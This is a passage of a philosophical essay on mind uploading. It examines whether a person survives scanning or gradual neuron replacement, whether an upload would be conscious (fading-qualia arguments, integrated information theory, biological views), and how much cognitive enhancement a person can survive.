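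Cooling a patient to 21 °C does not reliably silence the brain. During some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient and stop the circulation, and electrodes on the scalp can show when the brain's electrical activity disappears. *A Systematic Review of How Cardiopulmonary Bypass Parameters Influence Electroencephalogram Signals* reports that this happens at temperatures from 7.2 to 23.1 °C, with a mean of 13.6 °C. According to *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection*, between 75 and 88 per cent of patients still have some electrical activity at 20 °C, and silencing more than 95 per cent of brains takes a temperature of 12.7 °C. Wiley's patient may well have had a silent brain, but her temperature alone does not prove it.

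A flat recording does not prove that every neuron has stopped either. As *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest* explains, the electrodes pick up the combined signals of brain tissue, so they could miss scattered activity.

Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, looked for signs of awareness in 36 patients during such operations. Their equipment often failed, and they got usable recordings of brain activity from only nine patients. While circulation was stopped, six of the nine showed no brain activity and three showed slow waves like those of sleep. The researchers also played the names of three fruits to patients through headphones. None of the 35 patients they interviewed remembered hearing the names, though three guessed all the fruits correctly. Ross and colleagues treat this as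 a possible sign of unconscious learning, but the fruits were apple, pear and banana, which many people would guess anyway.

*Neurocognitive Monitoring and Care During Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Bypass* notes that brain activity returns once surgeons restore the blood supply and warm the patient. Some people have very likely kept their memories and character through a period in which the brain's electrical activity stopped or nearly stopped. This is good evidence that the brain stores both in its structure, as scan-and-copy requires. It also counts against the view that people survive only as long as their stream of consciousness, or the brain activity underlying it, never stops.

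The evidence does not affect Chalmers's four-step argument, which needs only the claim that an unbroken stream is enough for survival. It also does not show that anyone would survive scanning. A chilled patient wakes up with the same brain, so Weber and Olson can both explain why she is the same person. So can the philosopher Barry Dainton, who by Wiley's account holds that people last through unconscious periods as long as they keep the potential for continuous experience. A cold brain that doctors can warm up seems to have that potential, but it is much less clear that a file of scan data does.

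Wiley also argues against the stream with a thought experiment in which people believe that it breaks permanently at 12 °C. Alice arrives at a hospital with a recorded temperature below that, and Bob with one of 13 °C. Doctors revive both. For decades everyone, including Alice, believes that she is a copy of a dead woman and that Bob is the original Bob. Then someone discovers that both measurements were wrong and that Bob was the colder of the two. Since nobody could have noticed the mistake from how they behaved or felt, Wiley concludes that the supposed stream makes no difference to anything and that we should stop believing in it.

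That conclusion does not follow. A museum could mix up two identical chairs for a century, and one of them would still be the chair Darwin sat in. The story does show how little Alice's friends would lose by treating her as Alice.

### Accepting one procedure and refusing the other

A woman who would accept gradual replacement but refuse the scanner has to believe that her survival depends on how the artificial brain was made, not just on what it is like. If she refuses the scanner only because it would interrupt her consciousness, she will have trouble explaining why the chilled patients survived. She would do better to say that she needs to keep the same hardware. But then she has to believe that her hardware can change from living tissue into silicon without being destroyed, and that the same change would kill her if it happened too fast, even if there is no exact speed at which it becomes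 fatal.

These beliefs are consistent, and most people hold similar ones about ships and cars. She also has to care about keeping the same hardware, since Parfit would say that a scan could preserve everything that matters. The comparison with cars gives little support for caring about this, because few drivers would complain if the garage returned a different car that was exactly like the old one.

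If she kept these beliefs after uploading, they would limit what she could do. She would believe that copying her data to a faster computer and switching off the old one would kill her, just as the scanner would have. For the same reason, she could not travel over a network or rely on a backup to save her. To keep up with the machines, she would have to replace the parts of her artificial brain as slowly as the surgeons had replaced her neurons.

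## Whether an upload would be conscious

People who agree that a person survives wherever her psychology continues can still disagree about uploading, because some of them expect the upload to feel nothing. Chalmers says that if an upload without consciousness were all that remained of him, he would arguably not exist. People who trust only gradual replacement have the same worry, since replacing neurons slowly doesn't help if experience disappears along with them.

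Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as what it is like to see red or have a headache. No instrument detects it, and there is no generally accepted theory of why brains have it. Chalmers sides with the functionalists, who think consciousness depends on a system's causal organization rather than on living tissue. He admits that nobody has any idea how silicon could be conscious, but points out that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either. We know that brains are conscious, though, so he needs a further argument for computers.

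### The fading-consciousness argument

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that two systems with the same functional organization have the same kinds of experience. A description of this organization lists a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the parts. It leaves out what the parts are made of. The description must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation, and Chalmers thinks a description at the level of neurons would probably be sufficient.

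Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon duplicate of Chalmers called Robot feels nothing. Surgeons could then turn Chalmers into a copy of Robot by replacing one neuron at a time. Each chip does exactly what its neuron did, so his behaviour never changes. Imagine him at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, admiring the bright red and yellow uniforms. There are three possibilities:

1. His consciousness vanishes suddenly when the surgeons replace some particular neuron.
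2. It fades gradually as they replace more of them.
3. It stays, in which case Robot is conscious after all.

If experience vanished suddenly, surgeons could switch a whole field of it on and off by swapping a single neuron back and forth. They could repeat the experiment inside the neuron until the switch depended on only a few molecules. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law contains a jump of this kind. Small causes often have large effects, as in the weather, but intermediate causes then have intermediate effects.

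If consciousness faded during a gradual upload, a patient halfway through, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see tepid pink instead of bright red, hear the roar of a crowd as a distant rumble, and feel only a twinge of headache. Yet he would still rave about the bright red uniforms and complain about the noise. He would be sincere, and he would reason as well as ever. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that a conscious, rational being could be so wrong about his own experience. Experience does fade when people fall asleep, but their behaviour changes with it. Some blind patients insist that they can see, but their ability to form beliefs is impaired, unlike Joe's.

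The philosopher John Searle describes a patient who knows he is going blind as his neurons are replaced, but cannot say so. When doctors hold up a red object, he wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly report that he sees something red. Chalmers replies that the patient's horror would have to show up somewhere in the workings of his brain. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway, so nothing in his head supports the new belief that he is going blind. This reply is convincing to anyone who thinks beliefs depend on what goes on in the brain.

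The argument is weaker where it relies on Joe. Someone who thinks that Robot feels nothing already believes that a system can describe vivid experiences it doesn't have. Joe's descriptions come from the same pattern of causes, so that person shouldn't find it incredible that they are wrong too. Chalmers answers that Joe is conscious, whereas there would be nobody in Robot to be mistaken. This makes Joe's error stranger, but all our evidence that rational people judge their experiences accurately comes from people with intact brains, and Joe's brain is half silicon. The argument gives us good reason to expect a duplicate to be conscious, but it isn't a proof, and Chalmers doesn't claim that it is.

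A duplicate might be conscious but see blue where the original saw red. To rule this out, Chalmers imagines replacing the brain a tenth at a time. If the final duplicate saw blue, two neighbouring stages would have to have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could then take the silicon circuit responsible for the difference and install it in the earlier brain as a backup, with a switch to bring it into use. As they flipped the switch back and forth, an apple would look red, then blue, then red again to the patient while he stared at it. He would notice nothing, because his functioning would be the same. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case. If he is right, a perfect upload would have the same kinds of experience as the original.

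### Substitutes for neurons

The argument assumes that a substitute can duplicate the function of every relevant part of the brain. No computer could do this if neurons did something uncomputable. Chalmers notes that this would not refute his principle, since it applies only to functional duplicates. But the principle would then give no reason to think that an upload was conscious. Mogensen observes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is even compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar materials can have the right organization.

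The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield doubts that uploading will be feasible, because neurons keep adapting and are not fixed components. Chalmers replies that a simulation can include the chemistry behind the adaptation, given enough detail and perhaps centuries of work. Like Sandberg and Bostrom, he would accept errors no larger than the brain's ordinary noise.

But the argument strictly covers only exact duplicates. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, state the extra assumption needed to cover approximate ones. The difference between two systems' experiences must be no more than L times the difference in their organization, where L is a constant. Nobody knows how to measure L, but noise keeps changing the details of everyone's brain without any obvious upheaval in experience, which is some reason to think that L is not enormous.

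### Simulating and producing

Searle's main objection is that simulating something is different from producing it. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and a simulated stomach doesn't digest food. He thinks the brain produces consciousness through its specific causal powers, and that a computer doesn't acquire those powers by running a model of the brain. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The man gives the right answers without understanding them, and Searle concludes that following a program is never enough for understanding.

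The objection applies to any upload that is supposed to be conscious simply because it runs the right program, but not to all machines. Searle regarded the brain as a machine, and he accepted that people might build another with the same causal powers.

Chalmers argues that some properties survive simulation. A simulated computer is still a computer, for example, although a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. He thinks consciousness also survives, because it depends only on how a system is organized. Searle thinks consciousness is more like wetness, and the rainstorm example can't settle which of them is right.

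Kanai and Ma propose that a computer's own physical states would have to affect one another, and respond to interference, in the same pattern as the brain's. Running a program that people interpret as a brain would not be enough. A film of a brain fails this test because altering one frame has no effect on the next. A stored connectome fails because nothing is happening in it. A digital computer running an emulation might pass or fail, depending on how its hardware and software are organized. They then prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of structure, any system with the brain's structure has the brain's consciousness. They admit that the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions, and they ask critics to identify which structure a simulation lacks.

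Searle's supporters may feel that they don't need to give such an account, because people knew that a model of a stomach couldn't digest food long before they understood digestion. But we can check for digestion in a way that we can't check for experience, because everyone agrees on what digestion does to food.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives the most precise account of what a simulation lacks. The theory uses a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures roughly how far a system's causal influence on itself goes beyond what its parts would have separately. On this theory, a system is conscious if its Φ is above zero and it neither contains nor is part of a system with higher Φ. The theory applies this test to the physical hardware, whatever program it runs. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*,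 explains why computers have low Φ. The brain is full of feedback loops, which raise Φ, whereas each transistor in a computer depends directly on only a tiny part of the rest. The theory therefore treats the computer as many small systems, each with hardly any Φ.

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude that computers running even faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing". *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three devices that each open a tollgate after counting eight coins, but have different causal structures because they are wired differently. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, analyse a basic computer that perfectly simulates a small network of on-off units. Under IIT, the computer and the network are not equivalent in experience, whatever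 function the network performs.

The theory therefore counts against consciousness in ordinary digital computers, but not in machines generally. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Koch says in *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?* that human-level consciousness in a machine would require neuromorphic computers, whose circuits are physically arranged somewhat like networks of neurons.

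This would matter a great deal to patients who chose gradual uploading. They might stay conscious if their artificial neurons did their processing inside the skull and signalled directly to one another, but they would gradually stop being conscious, with no change in behaviour, if the devices sent the work by radio to an ordinary computer. An upload who accepted the theory also couldn't move to whichever computer was fastest, because each new machine would need the right physical structure.

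Shanahan uses the replacement argument against Tononi's integrated information theory. He imagines that surgeons secretly replace Tononi's neurons with software. The resulting Twin Tononi still defends the theory and insists that he is conscious. When a scan of his head reveals the replacement, he has to dismiss the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up the theory. Shanahan expects him to give up the theory.

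Shanahan also imagines offering the real Tononi $10,000 to become his twin for a while, be tortured, and return to his biological brain with no memory of it. If the theory is true, Tononi would earn the money without suffering. Shanahan doubts that even a penniless believer would accept. He is surely right, but people can believe a theory without being certain of it, and even a small chance of feeling the torture is reason enough to refuse.

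Shanahan's better objection is that Φ does not help explain why Tononi says he is conscious. Tononi and his twin say so for the same reasons, but the theory treats Tononi's certainty as knowledge and the twin's as an illusion. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) includes the reply that first-person experience validates the reports of healthy people, and that a system with substituted parts would lack this validation. That could be true, but the twin would also say that his experience validated his reports, and an observer could not tell which of them was right.

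Kanai and Ma question why the theory should take transistors as a computer's basic units, when combinations of transistors might better capture the computer's own organization. They also note that the theory allows a system to be conscious at only one level of detail. Without that rule, the emulated neurons might support experience at their own level, whatever the transistors did. They don't claim to have refuted the rule, but the case against conscious uploads depends heavily on it.

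### Living matter

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defended a biological view of consciousness in 2025. Kanai and Ma describe this kind of view as holding that consciousness may require things that living cells do, such as running a metabolism or keeping the organism alive. A computer could model a metabolism in detail without keeping itself alive. Kanai and Ma accept that if these processes are essential, a digital simulation without them would not be conscious, but they ask what the processes contribute to experience. Seth's view counts against consciousness in ordinary computers and most robots. A machine that really fed and maintained itself might still be conscious, unless the biological material itself matters.

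The biologist Johannes Jaeger is much blunter in *The Cyborg Myth*. In a talk at the Medical University of Vienna on 26 February 2026, he accused believers in uploading of an "abstraction fallacy", mistaking a description for the thing it describes, because they treat the mind as a pattern that could be extracted from the brain. In his view, scientists abstract this pattern from living tissue, which does far more than the pattern describes.

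Jaeger thinks the replacement argument fails at the first neuron. A ship's plank has a fixed job, but a neuron's behavior keeps changing with its history and surroundings. Nobody can list in advance everything a neuron might do, so nobody could know that a device would do the same. He traces this to how cells make themselves. Proteins fold properly only in the right chemical conditions, and the cell maintains those conditions partly with proteins that have already folded. Following the biologist Robert Rosen, Jaeger argues that a system organized in this circular way has no fixed set of possible states, so no program could capture everything it might do. In a computer, by contrast, the software cannot rebuild the hardware it runs on.

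Some of these criticisms are mistaken. Jaeger says the argument assumes that neurons communicate only by electrical impulses, but Chalmers gives his chips equipment for handling chemical signals and would replace the brain's other cells too if they mattered. Jaeger also says that a living system cannot be stopped while its parts are replaced, because any interruption would kill it. But heart patients who have been cooled wake up after electrical activity in their brains has stopped, although their cells stay alive throughout.

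Jaeger's point about open-ended behaviour is stronger. He accepts that programs can simulate a cell's behaviour, but says they can't simulate everything it might do in future. A chip might therefore replace a neuron for an afternoon but not for forty years. But an upload that gradually departed from what the brain would have done might still be conscious, just as the original person would have been if her life had gone differently. To show otherwise, Jaeger also needs to show that only a self-making system can have experiences, and he says much more about how cells differ from computers than about why this difference matters to experience.

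The charge of abstraction is fair against anyone who thinks a scan stored on a disk is a person, but it doesn't apply to a running upload, which consists of physical activity in a machine. Jaeger would say it is the wrong kind of activity, because he rules out any system that keeps hardware and software separate, even one in a robot body. He does allow that there may be minds based on "utterly alien chemistries".

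### When the upload stops being a duplicate

Suppose Chalmers is right and a woman's upload is conscious on its first day. She uploaded to improve herself, and the changes she makes will soon give her a different organization from the brain she had. The replacement argument covers only systems with the same organization as a conscious brain, so it will no longer show that she is conscious.

Chalmers's principle that systems with the same functional organization have the same kind of conscious experience would still apply to an uploaded person after some kinds of growth. If she were copied exactly, each copy would have the same organization. The principle might also still apply if she ran faster, because Chalmers's definition of organization doesn't include durations, although Kanai and Ma allow that timing may matter. If she added a larger memory or a new sense, her old organization might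 survive as part of a bigger one, but it would no longer describe the whole system. A complete redesign might leave none of it.

Joe was hard to believe in because his experience faded while his functioning stayed the same. Fading is ordinary when functioning also changes, as it does when people fall asleep. An upgrade changes functioning, so Chalmers's argument doesn't rule out one that dims the woman's experience. Suppose engineers gave her a module that supplied the answers to sums, so that she no longer experienced working them out. She might welcome the change. But if they did the same for seeing, planning and conversation, the resulting system might outperform her at everything while experiencing very little.

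Chalmers's reasoning suggests one safeguard. If conscious, rational beings can generally judge their own experience, she should notice any fading and could refuse further upgrades. Unlike Joe, whose chips forced him to behave as before, she would be free to complain. This works only if the upgrades don't impair that judgement. It also protects her only against gradual loss, because if an upgrade ended her consciousness at once, she couldn't notice or object.

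Otherwise she would need a theory of which kinds of organization are conscious. Integrated information theory does apply to redesigned minds, but it gives her another reason to be careful. If she connected herself closely enough to a larger system, the whole might have the highest Φ, and according to the theory she would then have no experience of her own.

### What could count as evidence

The most direct evidence would come from people with partial neural replacements. Surgeons could install a circuit like the one in Chalmers's experiment, flip the switch, and ask the patient whether the apple's color had changed. Chalmers is confident that the patient would report a constant shade of red. He says such evidence "will not be a proof" but would be hard to dispute seriously.

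The patient's report would not test the principle, because a perfect substitute would make her say that the apple had stayed red whether or not it had. If she said that she was going blind, surgeons would conclude that the circuit had failed to do the neurons' job, so even that report would not count against the principle. Switching her back wouldn't help either, because any memory of seeing red would depend on what the circuit had done. The experiment would still be worth doing, since it could show that working substitutes for neurons are possible, which Jaeger doubts.

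Researchers can also test theories of consciousness on ordinary human brains. An article in Scientific American argues that the results will bear on whether machines can be conscious, because rival theories imply opposite answers. If integrated information theory predicted unusually well when people are conscious, we would have more reason to trust what it implies about computers. But two theories could make the same predictions about every human brain and different ones about silicon hardware.

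Reports from an enhanced upload would be different, because her new design need not guarantee what she says. If she reported that an upgrade had dimmed her experience, that would be a good reason to reverse it. A report of richer experiences than any human has had would be harder to interpret, because she would have inherited the human habit of talking about experience and might keep it even if she were no longer conscious.

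## How much growth a person can survive

Suppose an upload is conscious and is the same person as the original human. That person might live for thousands of years. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argues that a mind whose capacity never increased would resemble "a repeating tape loop" within a few thousand years, so the person could live forever only by growing. But he wonders what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown great enough could have with the one it started as.

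Vinge's tape loop must refer to her interests running out, since a brain with 10^14 synapses has enough possible states to run for far longer than the stars will burn without repeating one. Whether her interests would run out depends partly on what she remembers, because someone who has forgotten a novel can enjoy it again. But a mind with a fixed memory and an endless life has to forget nearly everything. If she forgot the oldest things first, she would lose the life she had uploaded to continue. She could keep her earliest memories and overwrite the later ones instead, but then she would be close to Vinge's loop. So refusing to grow would not protect her ties to her earlier self.

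Growth would at least give her room to keep the old memories. Vinge expects the later mind to be everything the original was and vastly more, so he fears indifference rather than forgetting. He compares the change to A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive life based on growing crystals. The comparison is not very comforting, because if Cairns-Smith was right, biological life replaced the crystals, and nobody would say that the crystals had survived.

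### One component at a time

Chalmers is more hopeful. He thinks a person could survive even a change to their mind's architecture, its basic design for storing and processing information, if engineers overhauled one component at a time and kept reasonable psychological continuity between stages.

This resembles his argument about replacing Dave's brain over a hundred months, but that argument relied partly on Dave's mind staying the same. Each silicon circuit did exactly what the old tissue had done, whereas an enhancement replaces a component so that the new one will do something different. Someone who claims that a growing upload is slowly dying can therefore name the memories, beliefs and habits that have gone, while anyone who made that claim about Dave had trouble naming anything he was losing except tissue.

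Chalmers does not define "reasonable" continuity, but one possible standard is Parfit's rule that half the usual number of direct connections is enough. In an invented example, a woman has 4,000 direct connections with her recent self, and each upgrade keeps 90 per cent of the connections she had just before it. Between upgrades, new memories and beliefs bring the total back to 4,000. The table shows how many connections still link her to the woman she was before the first upgrade. The last column shows the number if engineers can protect the 1,000 connections she cares about most and each upgrade keeps 90 per cent of the others.

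| Upgrades | Left if all are equally at risk | Left if 1,000 are protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 (90 per cent) | 3,700 (93 per cent) |
| 3 | 2,916 (73 per cent) | 3,187 (80 per cent) |
| 7 | 1,913 (48 per cent) | 2,435 (61 per cent) |
| 14 | 915 (23 per cent) | 1,686 (42 per cent) |
| 22 | 394 (just under 10 per cent) | 1,295 (32 per cent) |

Neighbouring stages always share at least 90 per cent of their connections, so she would still be psychologically continuous with the original woman after two thousand upgrades. But after seven upgrades she has fewer than half of her direct connections to that woman, and after twenty-two she has fewer than one in ten. Protecting memories and attachments would slow the loss and eventually stop it, if engineers could really preserve them while rebuilding the rest of the mind.

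If continuity is what matters, an uploaded person need not fear any amount of growth, as long as no single step is too large. She could look forward to being superintelligent in the same way she looks forward to next week.

If connectedness is what matters, no upgrade kills her, and at every stage she has good reason to want the next one. But if she signs up for twenty-two upgrades because she wants to be superintelligent, most of the benefit will go to someone else, much as it would if she left her money to a distant cousin.

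Parfit thinks that both relations matter and that connectedness matters more. If so, she always has some reason to care about the distant superintelligence, because continuity persists, but less than she has to care about her near future. If each relation counted for half, which is an arbitrary choice, her concern for the mind that emerged from the twenty-second upgrade should be about 55 per cent of what it would be with every connection intact. A reduced share in a life a hundred times better than her present one could still be worth choosing. But she should not count all of that better life as her own gain, as people often do when they imagine becoming superintelligent.

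### Schneider's warning

Schneider's *Future Minds* (2008) describes the life that transhumanists hope for. In 2025 a technophile adds an internet connection to her retina, then extra circuits to her working memory. By 2060 many small enhancements have changed her greatly, and people without them seem intellectually disabled to her. By 2600 she is superintelligent, and the only real difference between her and an AI of standard design is that she was once human.

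Schneider doubts that the same person would exist throughout this growth. Philosophers call a property essential if a thing cannot lose it and still exist. An espresso machine still exists after it is turned off, but not after it has melted. If an enhancement removed one of a person's essential properties, the person with the sharper mind would be somebody else, and knowingly choosing that enhancement would be tantamount to suicide. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, adds that people who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it.

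Her main target is patternism, a version of the psychological view on which a person is essentially a certain computational pattern, made up of her senses, memories, reasoning and so on. Patternists can handle the extremes. Erasing a woman's childhood would destroy something essential to her, while letting tiny robots maintain her cells would not. Schneider finds the cases in between unclear:

- a procedure that erases the memory of a bad relationship;
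- a memory chip that helps a student do better at law school;
- a new sense, such as a bat's ability to find its way by echoes.

She suspects that the path to superintelligence runs through changes of this middling size.

She argues that even deleting a few memories to get rid of bad chess habits might be a problem, and supports this with a story Thomas Reid told in 1785. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he captures an enemy flag, and he still remembers the flogging. As an old general he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If memory made people identical, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy. Reid's story refutes any theory that requires direct memories. Parfit's overlapping chains avoid the problem by linking the general to the boy through the officer.

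Schneider allows that patternists might make this kind of repair. She suggests that an enhancement would be safe if it changed the brain in ways that mimicked its natural changes. But becoming superintelligent requires changes that are nothing like natural ones, so she thinks transhumanists still have to explain which properties a person can lose and still survive.

That is a fair demand, but nobody can meet it for ordinary life either. No theory lists which changes from illness, grief or religious conversion would turn a person into somebody else. "Suicide" also seems too strong a word for most of her middling cases, because a law student who kept nearly all her memories and character would pass any plausible psychological test of identity. The warning is stronger against a long series of enhancements. A clinic could truthfully tell a customer each year that her latest upgrade was minor,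 and she could still end up with very little of her original memories and character.

Schneider also objects that uploading breaks a person's path through space and time. This objection sets no limit on growth, because a mind that stayed in one place and changed a little at a time would follow an unbroken path however alien it became.

### A shop for minds

In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a shop in 2045 called the Center for Mind Design. Customers can buy Human Calculator for a savant's skill at mathematics, or Zen Garden for the meditative states of a Zen master. They may soon be able to buy Merge, a bundle of enhancements that gradually moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years.

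If people are essentially their brains, Merge kills the customer by replacing her brain tissue. If people depend on psychological continuity, it could still kill her by altering her memory or personality too radically. Turner and Schneider see no way to test which theory is right, since the customer would feel like the original either way. They recommend "metaphysical humility", meaning that people should be slow to stake their lives on a theory that philosophers still dispute. Sellers of brain enhancements should have to tell customers about the dispute, as drug companies must disclose medical risks. Customers might also see a counsellor first, as many American patients do before genetic testing.

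Turner and Schneider advise choosing enhancements that supplement the brain without replacing any of it. But a woman could keep every neuron, attach a machine that did most of her thinking, and within ten years be less like her old self than an upload who had turned down every improvement. They concede that a person might not survive a sufficiently radical enhancement even if it left the brain intact. Too much psychological change is a separate risk from replacing the brain, and people who never upload could face it too.

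People who believe there is no self don't think they have this kind of survival to lose. Nautilus notes that they might still choose enhancement, because they want the universe to contain more superintelligence and would be glad if their successor contributed to it.

### Agar on caring about the past

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that radical enhancement could cut people off from their past without erasing any of it. According to Danaher's summary for IEET, Agar starts from the way people remember their lives. The brain keeps only an outline of the important points of an experience and fills in the rest when needed, drawing on the person's present knowledge, skills and interests. Ronald Reagan, who had Alzheimer's disease, was said to have eventually forgotten that he had been president. Agar speculates that the outlines of those years may have survived, and that Reagan had lost the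 background knowledge needed to fill them in.

Enhancement could also disrupt this process, because an enhanced woman would probably have excellent records of her past but might no longer find it worth recalling. Danaher had cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote, and was proud of it. He expects that a radically enhanced version of himself would think no more of the ride than he now thinks of a walk in the park, and wouldn't bother to remember it.

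Agar uses the example of Anaplian, a character in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter* who comes from a world with roughly sixteenth-century technology. After her enhancements she can sense radio waves, operate machines by thought, and switch off pain and fatigue. She also cares less and less about who she used to be. Danaher points out that her people were backward and patriarchal, so she had good reasons to lose interest in them. Agar thinks radical enhancement would tend to have this effect even on someone from a better place.

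Agar wants his argument to work for two senses of "identity": being the same person as before, and having whatever makes one's continued existence worthwhile. The argument is weak for the first sense. People already live without revisiting most of their past. Few people would say that Reagan had ceased to exist when he forgot the White House, and he had lost more than a woman who could look up her old bicycle rides but never does.

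The argument is much stronger for the second sense, because much of what people value depends on having human abilities. A long bicycle ride is an achievement because legs get tired. A woman who spent two years learning Polish to talk to her husband's grandmother would have trouble seeing the point of all that study if she could now learn a language in a second. Friendship also depends on a rough equality, in which each friend can sometimes surprise or advise the other, and Schneider's enhanced technophile has little in common with people who stayed as they were. If a woman wants to keep living for her cycling, her family and her friends, a future in which none of these interests her offers little of what she wanted, even if she survives.

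Her family and friends might grow at the same pace, which would save the friendships. She would also achieve new things, since a mind a thousand times as capable could take on harder problems. But these achievements would replace the things she values now. How much she should mind depends on whether she wants those particular things or just a life with projects and people in it.

### Growing up

Children go through something similar. A boy of six may care most about dinosaurs, and at thirty he may care about his daughter, his mortgage and local elections, none of which would have made sense to him at six. Agar uses a comparison with childhood to support his case, and it does show how completely a person's interests can change. But hardly anyone thinks the boy has died, or that he would have been better off staying six.

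The comparison is a good reply to the claim that a great increase in intelligence must destroy a person, because every adult has been through one. It is weaker evidence that a particular adult should want another. The boy knew adults who could truthfully tell him that growing up was worth it, but the first person to become superintelligent would have nobody to ask. A child also has fewer commitments to abandon than a woman of forty, who may have a marriage and half a life's work. And the boy would have grown older whatever he chose, so nobody had to persuade him that his adult interests would be better than his interest in dinosaurs.

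A slow transition would help. With a hundred years between upgrades, a woman could build her new abilities into her life, talk the changes over with friends who were making them too, and decide against the next upgrade if she disliked the last. But in the illustration above, twenty-two upgrades leave her with under a tenth of her original connections whether they take two years or two thousand. Over two thousand years, though, she might have lost as many without upgrading, and then it would be unfair to blame the upgrades.

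### Change as the normal condition

In *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, a reply to Schneider's book, Coseru (2024) suggests that the whole problem may come from thinking of people as things. If a person is a thing with fixed essential properties, every change is a possible threat. Coseru prefers to treat organisms as processes, for which change is fundamental, and he thinks this fits contemporary biology better. A conversation, for example, is a process that can move from football to marriage without ending, and no topic has to last throughout.

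Viewing a person as a process makes growth much less alarming, but it doesn't remove every limit, because processes can end. A conversation that turns into a fight stops being a conversation at some point, even if nobody can say exactly when. A process theorist therefore still has to explain what allows a person to continue through all the changes.

Coseru's answer involves how the parts of a living body belong together. The heart, blood and blood vessels work as one system, and an organism can generate, organize and regulate itself. He finds it hard to imagine these capacities in a machine that depends on assembly lines, power grids and outside maintenance. He also thinks his view may limit the possibility of superintelligent minds modelled on biological ones.

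So on the process view, a person with a living brain can survive a great deal of change, but an upload has no assurance that she continues the process that went on in her brain. An upload who maintained her own hardware and power supply would have a better claim to continue it, though she would still have to explain how a single process passed from the brain to the machine.

### Five kinds of growth

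Whether growth threatens a person also depends on what grows. Some improvements leave nearly all of her old connections in place, while others could break most of them at once.

Extra speed is the least risky kind of growth, because a faster mind can keep the same memories, motives and organization. Vinge calls a mind with human abilities that merely runs faster "weakly" superhuman, and he doubts that speed alone would amount to much. He asks whether a dog's mind, running very fast through a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. Speed would also bring on the tape loop sooner. An upload who thought a thousand times faster than before would experience three thousand years in three calendar years, so she would soon need some other kind of growth.

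Turner and Schneider point out that, on the psychological view, a device that recovers memories a person would otherwise have lost adds to her connections with her earlier self. This could help someone with Alzheimer's disease as well as someone who wants to live for ten thousand years. The benefit is less certain on the narrative view of Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd, who think a person must also hold her life together with a story about it. Small cameras worn around the neck can already take pictures at intervals, and these are made into a visual record with something like a plot. If software decided which events mattered, the story would be a biography rather than an autobiography. Perfect recall might also tempt her to live in the past and make it harder to get over a bereavement.

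A new sense need not remove anything a person already has. Schneider counts echolocation among the unclear cases, but it seems to be one of the easier ones. A woman who could suddenly hear the shape of a room would still have her memories, her opinions and her marriage. The risk is indirect. She might spend so much time enjoying the new sense that her old interests faded, as Anaplian's did, but an absorbing new hobby can have the same effect.

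Changing a person's motives can do more damage than changing anything else in the mind by the same amount. Technicians might remove a woman's fear of spiders and only help her. But if an equally small adjustment removed her attachment to her daughter, it could destroy most of what held her life together, even if she kept every memory of the child, because so many of her plans, habits and feelings depended on that attachment. People's motives sometimes change just as much naturally. But when a woman gives up medicine after ten exhausting years in a hospital, she can explain the change by what happened to her and what she thought about it, because it grew out of the rest of her mind in a way that a technician's adjustment would not.

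Chalmers had in mind the case of a new architecture, which casts doubt on counting connections. A strong human chess player may believe that her knight is badly placed. A chess program may assess the same position correctly by comparing millions of continuations, without containing anything that corresponds neatly to that belief. If her mind came to work in the program's way, she might play better than ever, but it would be hard to say whether she still held her old opinion about the knight, or her old opinions about her friends. Some of her connections might be neither kept nor lost, and then nobody could say whether a stage met Parfit's standard. Replacing one component at a time would help as long as each new component could still work with the old ones, because they would have to exchange something like beliefs and wishes. Once most of the old components were gone, the new ones would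 no longer need to exchange anything of that kind.

The kinds of growth a person most clearly survives therefore do the least to make her a peer of better-designed machines. An upload with a huge memory and three new senses might live very happily, but she would probably still reason like a human.

### Approving each step

She could try to protect herself by stopping after each upgrade to ask whether she was glad of it and wanted to go on. If twenty-two successive versions of her all said yes, it might seem fussy to object.

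The difficulty is that the upgrade has changed the mind giving the answer. Danaher, in his summary of Agar for IEET, compares the problem to the decision to start smoking, which game theorists often treat as a game between a person's present and future selves. The present self would enjoy smoking but, on reflection, cares more about staying healthy in later life. If she starts, her future self will be addicted and will prefer smoking to quitting. She can't rely on that self to protect her health, so she has to avoid the first cigarette or restrict her later choices, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. She may be just as unable to rely on a radically enhanced self to protect her present interests. People also tend to care more about their future than their past, and if the enhanced self has the same bias, it will have even less reason to protect the interests of its earlier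 self.

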